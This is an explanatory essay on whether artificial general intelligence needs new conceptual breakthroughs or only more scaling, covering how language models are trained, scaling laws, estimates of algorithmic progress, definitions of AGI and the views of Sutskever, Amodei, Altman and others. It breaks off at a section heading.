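# Does artificial general intelligence still need conceptual breakthroughs? The arguments, the evidence and Ilya Sutskever's view

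## The question and how today's AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Some researchers expect to reach it with the methods AI companies already use, given more computing power, more data and a lot of engineering. Others think somebody must first discover something new about how machines learn.

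Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, belongs to the first camp. He has said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, presents him as the archetypal "scaling maximalist". Ilya Sutskever, once chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, disagrees. He expects AI to have a very strong effect on the economy, but in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because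 today's models generalize so much worse than people do.

In the working definition, "cognitive work" includes tasks like writing software, reviewing a contract or planning an experiment, but not manual labour. The definition is met once a system with these abilities exists, which may be well before many people use it. Sarma and colleagues use a similar standard (most economically valuable work, at or above human level), while other definitions are stricter or looser. On a loose enough definition, AGI already exists, which would settle the dispute. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted a new OpenAI model with the words "AGI has arrived", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

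### How a model is made

One example of today's AI systems is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model in *AI #197* in December 2026. OpenAI does not publish a full account of how it builds its models, but companies across the industry build theirs in broadly the same way.

The model starts as a very large neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Engineers then feed in an enormous quantity of text and code, cut into words or parts of words called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This process, repeated over trillions of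 tokens, is called pre-training.

Learning to predict text can produce useful abilities, because a network that can reliably predict the last line of a worked calculation must have some way of getting the calculation right. The same goes for the next move in a chess game or the next line of a computer program. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that learning to predict supplies the intelligence and that the many other techniques in use mostly put it to use.

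Pre-training is usually judged by how well the finished network predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports this as log-perplexity, where lower is better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, an account of Pachocki's essay, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, GPT-4 was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

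A pre-trained model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, because many web pages look like that. So the company trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights according to a score. The tasks are mostly ones where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. Sutskever described the simplest version to Patel. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to arrive at a solution, a grader scores the solution, and the training program applies that one score to every step. The model learns nothing until it has produced a solution, and only a little from each long attempt, so the method takes a lot of computation.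 In pre-training, companies simply used all the data, but in RL someone has to choose what the model practises. Sutskever has heard that every company has teams that only build new practice tasks.

Training then stops, and customers begin to use the model. Today's systems also use extra computation at this stage. Before answering a hard question, the model writes out long intermediate working. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on a partial result or go back and correct a mistake. Longer working uses more computation on the question. The operator can also run the same question many times and keep the best attempt.

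A model on its own only takes in tokens and puts out tokens. To do anything else it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that passes the user's request to the model and checks the output for commands such as "search for this" or "run these tests". The harness carries out the commands and adds the results to the model's input. It also shortens that input when it grows too long, and starts again when an attempt fails. A system that repairs a fault in a large program overnight is a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can change the results a good deal even when the model stays the same.

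### What the model keeps and what it loses

The model's weights store everything it retains from training, including grammar, facts about the world, programming habits and the problem-solving routines that RL has strengthened. Any other information it uses comes from its context, the text it is processing at a given moment. The context includes the user's instructions, any documents, search results and the model's own working so far, and its length is limited.

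Suppose a user spends an afternoon teaching the model the unusual way her company records its invoices, and by the end it handles them well. When she closes the session, the model's weights are the same as they were that morning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes the context as a disconnected text window that disappears when the conversation ends, which is a fair description of the normal case. Having the model reason for longer doesn't change this, because the reasoning it writes out is also part of the context.

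There are ways around this. A harness can save notes to a file and put them back into the context the next day, without changing the model itself. A company may also use old conversations when it trains a later model, which may bring a lasting change, but only in that new model and months after the conversations took place.

### Four terms for learning

Much of the argument about missing ideas turns on four terms that are easy to run together.

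Generalization means performing well in situations that differ from the training data. Sutskever gives the example of two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, although nobody could tell this from the contest results alone.

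Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, a comparison that Sutskever credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. (Counting fairly is harder than it looks, since the teenager arrives with many years of practice at seeing.)

Today's models are good at in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the prompt without any change to their weights. For example, if someone pastes three product descriptions into a chatbot and asks for a fourth in the same style, it can write one.

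Continual learning means acquiring lasting skills and knowledge after the initial training, without losing old ones. A new employee does this over her first six months as she gets to know the customers and the quirks of the company's software without forgetting how to do arithmetic. Sutskever thinks a human being would not count as an AGI as many people use the term, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge at any given time and rely heavily on continual learning instead.

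### How scaling became the main strategy

Scaling means improving a model by enlarging the network, the data or the compute (the amount of calculation) while keeping the method the same. It was attractive because the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow, and researchers can fit that curve on small models and then extend it to large ones. Each doubling of an input brings roughly the same fractional improvement, so steady gains require ever larger increases in that input. The curve doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given level of error, and Pachocki stresses that this was not obvious in advance.

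The best-known defence of relying on computation, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates large language models. It describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then stopped helping, and a more general method that used far more computation eventually overtook them. In 1997 a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of hand-written knowledge about words and sounds, and general methods also won out in computer vision.

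In his essay, Sutton argues against relying on human knowledge about particular subjects. He favors search and learning, the two general methods he thinks can grow without limit, and doesn't mention text prediction. He also grants that progress in his examples came only after the computing power arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took research. A critic of today's methods can therefore accept the whole essay and still hold that the right general method hasn't been found, although people often cite the essay as proof that no new ideas are needed.

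In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, and the company's GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. This supported the scaling hypothesis, the view that enlarging the same kind of network would keep producing new and more general abilities. Scaling also suited investors. Sutskever, who dates an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, told Patel that companies loved it as a very low-risk way to spend money, because more data and compute would surely bring something, whereas a research team might find nothing.

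By late 2024 confidence in pre-training had weakened. News outlets reported that larger training runs at several laboratories were bringing smaller gains than expected. The supply of text also looked like a limit. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Attention moved to RL. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Within a year Sutskever was repeating an unverified claim from Twitter that companies now used more compute on RL than on pre-training.

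The doubts became easier to assess in November 2026, when OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13 of its base models (models fresh from pre-training) on a fixed sample of its own code. Ajeya Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a researcher who writes about language models, states his conclusion in the title *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

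The figures since February support his claim, although pre-training at OpenAI went through some slow years before that. But the figures come from one company and one kind of text, and they show error by date rather than by amount of compute, so they cannot separate the effect of bigger training runs from the effect of better methods. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal, and that explanation is consistent with both sides of the argument.

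### What the answer changes for forecasts

If the current recipe is enough, forecasters can at least work from things that companies plan and count. According to Sarma and colleagues, compute for training the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A forecaster can extend that trend, allow for limits on money, chips and electricity, and estimate when it will reach the level that AGI seems to need, though that level is uncertain.

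If an idea is missing, AI performance can keep improving for years without reaching artificial general intelligence. The arrival date then depends on a discovery, and there is no trend for predicting discoveries. Sarma and colleagues say that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They associate scaling maximalists with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, people who expect to need targeted innovations with the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think the present approach will hit fundamental limits with the 2050s or later.

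In practice, spending and discovery are harder to separate than this suggests. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian press summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports that "effective" compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 and better training algorithms for a factor of three to six, with growing investment adding to both. The better algorithms come from researchers, whose many modest ideas have so far added up to a rate that can be projected. Projecting that rate is very different from predicting when someone will have a single large idea that nobody has had yet.

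Pachocki thinks even that may change. He writes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he considers it possible that AI-driven research will lead to a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027". That has not happened, and he works for a company that is trying to build AI that can do this research. If it did happen, more compute would lead to discoveries as well as larger models, and forecasters who believe that an idea is missing would also have to track spending on compute.

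## What counts as a conceptual breakthrough, and what "necessary" means

The claim that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough means little without a definition of one, because every new AI model differs in some way from the last. The working definition here is a new idea about how a system learns or represents things that would not come from enlarging or tuning the existing method. This excludes most of what AI companies announce, but sensible people still disagree about many cases.

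### Kinds of advance

The simplest way to improve a model is to keep the network's design and training procedure the same and add more chips, text or practice tasks.

An engineering improvement delivers the same result faster, more cheaply or more reliably. FlashAttention, for instance, saves time and energy without changing how much arithmetic a training run needs.

A new component is a part added to the network or a stage added to its training, while the rest of the method stays the same. The network still learns through many small adjustments to its weights and still stops learning when training ends.

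A new principle of learning would be more fundamental. It might let a system keep changing its own weights as it works without losing what it already knows, or master a subject from a handful of books. Either ability would count only if no amount of tuning could get today's methods to do the same, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

A new principle of learning clearly counts as a conceptual breakthrough, and a larger training run clearly doesn't. Most of the arguments are about new components, which fall between the two and which other writers classify in different ways. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances by size into business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs" and "paradigm shifts". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, separates "evolutions" of the current approach from paradigm shifts such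 as completely new architectures or training procedures. It counts a topic as an evolution if a very large research community is already working on it. This test is slightly odd, because an idea could begin as a paradigm shift and turn into an evolution just by becoming popular.

### Trying the categories on real cases

The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the obvious candidate for a breakthrough. Its leading predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, and the network can process a whole passage at once during training. Khoja and Hiscott put pre-trained transformers in their top category, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls the design "a key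 architectural breakthrough". The transformer also changed how a network represents text, which satisfies the working definition. But someone concerned only with how networks learn can reply that engineers train both designs to predict the next token, and do so by making the same kind of small adjustments to the weights. On that view, the transformer is an extremely good new component.

Training from human feedback works differently from pre-training. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and RL then trains the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. A product developer could call this a breakthrough because it helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that millions of people use, but a researcher interested in what the network knows could call it more of the same, since the model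 already had most of that knowledge after pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that related methods such as instruction tuning make a model more useful without making its pre-training more efficient.

OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, is harder to classify. Researchers had used RL for decades, and language models could already write out their working, but Khoja and Hiscott still take the first reasoning models as their yardstick for a standard breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues instead treat extra computation at the time of use as an evolution. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pre-training compute, though at a substantially higher cost per answer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute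 used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes less than two years at that rate. A believer in scaling could therefore argue that o1 only sped up progress the industry would have made anyway. But one average can hide large differences between tasks, and on long mathematical problems the older kind of model might have gained very little from ten times the pre-training.

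An external memory file, such as a harness's saved notes on how a company records its invoices, looks like plain engineering. The company might call it a breakthrough, because the system now remembers the rules from one day to the next. A machine-learning researcher will say that the model hasn't changed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls workarounds of this type "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. If notes could carry skills as well as facts, though, the file would do much of what people expect a new principle of learning to do, and few customers would care about the difference.

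### How much past progress came from ideas

One way to judge an idea without relying on labels is to measure how much compute it saved. If a new method reaches the same prediction error with half the compute, researchers say it has a compute-equivalent gain of two.

Ho and colleagues estimated these gains from historical records. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They started from a scaling law:

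L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could remove. (Ho and colleagues mostly left E out, because their data could not estimate it reliably.) The other letters are constants fitted to the results. They then let the effective values of N and D grow over time, so that a 2020 network counts as larger than a 2015 network with the same number of weights. Their measure of algorithmic progress is the growth rate that best fits the results.

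They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the compute that companies actually used grew about a millionfold. In a separate calculation that averages each factor's contribution, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

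The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation that Ho and colleagues themselves call naive, and nobody has trained a model that demonstrates it. Their method doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. It also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from human feedback or o1.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead. They removed recent improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured combined advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested factors such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100-fold. If the figure of 22,000 was even roughly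 right, these gains could not fully explain it.

Their explanation is that some ideas help more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how fast the error fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 training budgets gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling added another factor of 3.7. Researchers had found that the earlier advice on dividing the compute budget was wrong, and began training networks of a given size on more text. All the changes together come to a factor of 3,360, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

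This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, who attribute gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The experiments are fairly strong evidence against that view for small models, where the smaller changes added up to so little, but weaker evidence for large ones. The biggest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained in these comparisons had 29 million weights, and the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating its curve to vastly larger runs. The two big changes still make up most of the total when the assumed difference between the curves is 25% larger or smaller. But few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so a well-tuned one might do better than the curve predicts. The study also stops in 2023 and relies on other people's estimates for several important techniques.

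One of the two big changes was a correction to a budget formula, so large gains can come from an idea that hardly anyone would call a new principle of learning.

The two studies' estimates of the transformer's value, 7.2 and 352, differ mainly because Ho and colleagues assume that the transformer cuts the error by a fixed proportion, so its value barely changes with the size of the run. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, its value keeps growing. If so, the gain depends on both the design and the compute, and nobody can cleanly separate the contribution of ideas from that of scale. The transformer would have looked like a modest improvement at 2012 compute budgets, and 2023 budgets would have achieved much less without it.

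The historical record can't settle the matter, because better methods and bigger budgets arrived in the same years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could shrink Ho and colleagues' estimate by about a factor of ten. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. "Mixture of experts" models, for example, use only part of the network for each token. In a series of ever larger ones, the methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but the same series has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

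Later data have not resolved this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of about four- to fivefold a year, based on two families of Meta's LLaMA models, with ranges as wide as one to ten. It assumes the gains don't depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

Compute also affects which ideas researchers find. A method that looks useless in a small experiment may work well in a large one, and a laboratory that can't afford the large experiment may never learn this.

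### Meanings of "necessary"

Suppose that nobody had thought of the transformer. Was it necessary for the language models of 2023?

In the strictest sense, an idea is necessary if no feasible amount of compute would be enough without it. The transformer probably isn't necessary in this sense. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM's error kept falling as training runs grew, though more slowly than the transformer's, and the fitted curve shows no sign that it would have levelled off before reaching the 2023 level.

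In a weaker sense, an idea is necessary if the goal would be far too expensive without it. The transformer fits this definition much better. If the factor of 352 is right, a training run that cost $10 million with an early transformer would have cost about $3.5 billion with an LSTM. With compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have waited a little over four years to afford that. The wait would probably have been longer, because an LSTM processes text in order and gains less from running on many chips in parallel.

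People also call an idea necessary when they only mean that it will come before AGI. Most of today's leading language models are based on the transformer. If one of their successors becomes an AGI, the transformer will have come before AGI, even if LSTMs would eventually have led to AGI too.

A method can be possible in principle but require too much computation to be feasible. A chess program could in principle examine every possible continuation of a game, but no real computer could finish the job. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. The size of the gap matters, since needing 352 times as much computation delays a project, while needing a trillion times as much rules it out.

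These readings require different evidence. Building an AGI without the supposed missing idea would refute the strict claim. Supporting it would require a proof that the current method has a limit, or a performance curve that clearly levels off too early. A claim about expense needs a cost estimate. A claim that the idea will arrive first is a prediction about what researchers will do, and it implies no delay if they find the idea soon enough.

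With so many possible meanings, two people can expect the same future and still argue about it. Suppose Amara and Ben both believe that in 2029 a company will add a module that adjusts a small set of extra weights each night, using records of the day's work. Both think the first AI system to hold down an ordinary office job for a year will have this module. They also agree that a system without it could do the job by rereading all its past records before every decision, at a thousand times the cost. Amara says AGI needed a conceptual breakthrough, while Ben says it needed only scaling and the usual engineering. They could not bet against each other, because they differ only on whether the module is a new component or a new principle, and on whether a thousandfold saving makes it necessary.

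Khoja and Hiscott, for example, agree with Genewein and colleagues that today's systems lack continual learning and that AGI will need it or something very like it. Khoja and Hiscott say continual learning needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift, while Genewein and colleagues list it among the evolutions of the current approach. The two groups could therefore be cited for opposite answers to whether AGI needs a breakthrough.

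Still, plenty of disagreement is about more than definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data, even when they share a definition. If Ben thought the rereading system would do the job at only twice the cost, or Amara thought nobody would invent the module before 2045, they would have a disagreement they could bet on.

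### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

One test for AGI is economic: whether AI systems can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A company can prepare for this test one occupation at a time, building practice tasks for accountancy, then for contract law, and so on. A model that never learns on the job might pass if its training covered enough occupations and its harness saved good notes. People who use this test therefore have a fairly good reason to doubt that a new principle of learning is necessary.

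A stricter test would give the system a job its makers had not prepared it for and measure whether it became competent about as quickly as a capable newcomer. Practice tasks for particular occupations would help much less here. Sutskever's remark that people lack a great deal of knowledge and rely on continual learning suggests this sort of standard. Under this standard, a system that can't retain what it learns starts at a serious disadvantage, which strengthens the case that an idea is missing.

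Definitions can change forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such broad descriptions with a profile of abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

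| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, with large gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A typical memory task is to summarize the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before. A model whose harness keeps a notes file could plausibly do this, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider looking things up in a store of documents a substitute for real long-term memory.

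Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott went through the gaps one at a time. They expect ordinary research to close nearly all of them, including those in vision and hearing. The only exception is long-term memory storage, so on their analysis the argument about a missing idea depends on that one gap. This is a judgement about future research, not a test result, and they concede that some researchers, including LeCun, think an intuitive grasp of the physical world may also need a more fundamental advance.

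The total can mislead, because a system with no lasting memory could still score 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the two models with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together so that a strength can't make up for a zero. GPT-5's working memory falls from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9, because one of its four parts is at zero. A missing idea about memory therefore lowers the total by ten points when the scores are added, but reduces it almost to zero when they are multiplied.

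The profile is also getting old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models. The low vision and hearing scores may well be out of date, and the table can't show whether newer systems have made progress on memory.

The working definition of AGI, matching capable humans across most cognitive work, lies between the economic test and the stricter ones. It doesn't require every human ability, so a system with a weak memory could meet it if most cognitive work needed little learning on the job, or if good notes could replace that learning. A weak memory seems quite likely to be enough for a short, self-contained task such as checking a contract, but this is much less clear for a job that depends on months of experience with particular customers and colleagues.

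## The argument that scaling the current recipe is enough

The case that today's methods will reach AGI rests on four claims:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as the network, the data and the compute grow.
2. Lower error brings broader ability.
3. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and ordinary engineering will fix the faults that remain.
4. Companies can keep increasing compute and data for long enough.

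Anyone who accepts all four claims has little reason to wait for a new principle of learning. But the argument's best-known supporters rely on them to different degrees, and most also expect some new ideas.

### Who makes the argument

Amodei traces his version of the argument to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued there that cleverness and new techniques matter very little compared with a few basic ingredients. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believes this. As he remembered them, the ingredients are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or pursuing a goal through RL. The other two are technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable.

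The list is broader than it sounds. If someone found a third objective that scaled as well as those two, Amodei could say it fits an existing item on the list, while a critic could say it was the missing idea.

He is also less certain than his reputation suggests. He said that pre-training and RL, together with what a model learns from its context, "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, but that there may be gaps. He gives a 90% chance of this happening within ten years, and has a hunch, closer to 50/50, that it will take only one to three. Anthropic is also working on continual learning. He thinks the company has a good chance of solving it in a year or two, but expects most of the economic value to come even without it.

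Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the boldest statement in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, where he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, the company has traditionally defined AGI by economically valuable work, so his claim concerns the economic test and not the stricter ones. A year later he was more careful, telling a reporter for Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026) that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. I don't think we need a big one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Medium-sized breakthroughs sound much like new components, so he and some of his critics may disagree mainly about how big the remaining ideas are.

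Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most quantitative popular version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He projected that physical compute would grow roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms would contribute about as much again. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a chatbot can be allowed to work through a hard mathematics problem in steps instead of having to answer immediately. He thought it strikingly plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and said that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". But about half the growth in his straight line depends on researchers inventing better algorithms, and he also expected laboratories to need new methods to get around a shortage of text.

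Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that even if algorithmic progress stopped, "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", given enough of the right kinds of data. His colleague Trenton Bricken thought this automation would happen within five years even if companies had to train the model on each task separately, because white-collar salaries are so much larger than the cost of collecting the data. Neither expects algorithmic progress to stop.

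If they are right, the resulting system would probably pass the economic test for AGI but might still fail the newcomer's test. Their claim is therefore good support for a rapid economic effect, but weaker support for the view that today's learning methods lack nothing.

### What the scaling law predicts

The first claim has the most exact evidence behind it. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, to find out how best to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the results with the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted for their historical estimates:

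L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the prediction error (here an average per token), N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that no model could remove. A/N^α is the extra error from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra error from having finite text. The constants A and B set the size of these two extra errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

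Suppose a company gets 100 times more compute. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the company has to divide that factor of 100 between the network and the text. The best division shrinks both penalties at the same rate. If C is the amount of compute, this gives:

N grows as C^(β/(α+β))

D grows as C^(α/(α+β))

reducible error (the two penalties together) falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β))

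With the published exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, and 100^(−0.154) is about 0.49. So when the company trains a network eight times larger on about 12.5 times as much text, the reducible error roughly halves.

The total error changes much less. DeepMind's main model in the study, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula gives a reducible error of about 0.24 and a total of about 1.93. With 100 times the compute, the total falls to about 1.81. A total of 1.93 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a total of 1.81 reduces that number to 6.1.

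Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They recovered data points from one of the original charts and found that the published formula did not match them well. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, so reducible error falls as C^(−0.178), and 100 times more compute leaves about 44% of it. That is a larger proportional reduction than the original formula predicts, but the total error falls less because the corrected reducible error is smaller to begin with. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, 100 times more compute lowers the total from about 1.97 to 1.89.

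A formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion weights may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. But the general pattern has held over a very large range of compute, and few critics of scaling dispute it.

Even if the scaling law holds, each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before, because on the original exponents it multiplies the reducible error by about 0.7. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Both can be true only if ever smaller reductions in error bring equal gains in intelligence. The scaling law can't show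 whether they do, because it predicts only error.

### From lower error to broader ability

Amodei saw error fall and abilities broaden together from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2. He recalls that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalize well, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. He told Patel that RL is now going through the same change, expanding from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks, and that the aim is to cover enough variety for the model to generalize rather than teach it every skill.

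Research on how models work internally offers this argument some support. Bricken, who studies how networks represent information, and Douglas told Patel that small models tend to use separate neurons for different languages, while larger models share more neurons across languages even though they have more room to keep them apart. Bricken also thinks today's models may be too small. He compares a model of about two trillion weights with a human brain of 30 to 300 trillion synapses, though he admits he doesn't know how to convert weights into synapses.

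Nobody can infer a specific ability from this curve, because L is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with difficult reasoning. A model could become much better at proofs while L hardly changed. It could also lower L by learning the layout of millions of web pages, without getting any better at proofs.

Long tasks complicate the relationship further. If a job has 50 steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such jobs. At 99% per step it finishes about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A small, smooth improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. This supports the case for scaling, since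 an ability that seems absent may appear with more scaling. But to predict that, a forecaster would need to know how reliable each step is and how that reliability will change when the error falls from 1.93 to 1.81.

The formula also describes error on text that resembles the training data. It could be exactly right even if a model still handled unfamiliar situations poorly. Sutskever can therefore accept the formula and still doubt that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

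Genewein and colleagues say that ability might grow linearly with effective compute, exponentially, or at some rate in between. The evidence for the second claim is therefore the impressive record of past models, and there is no law for extrapolating from it.

### Fixing the remaining faults

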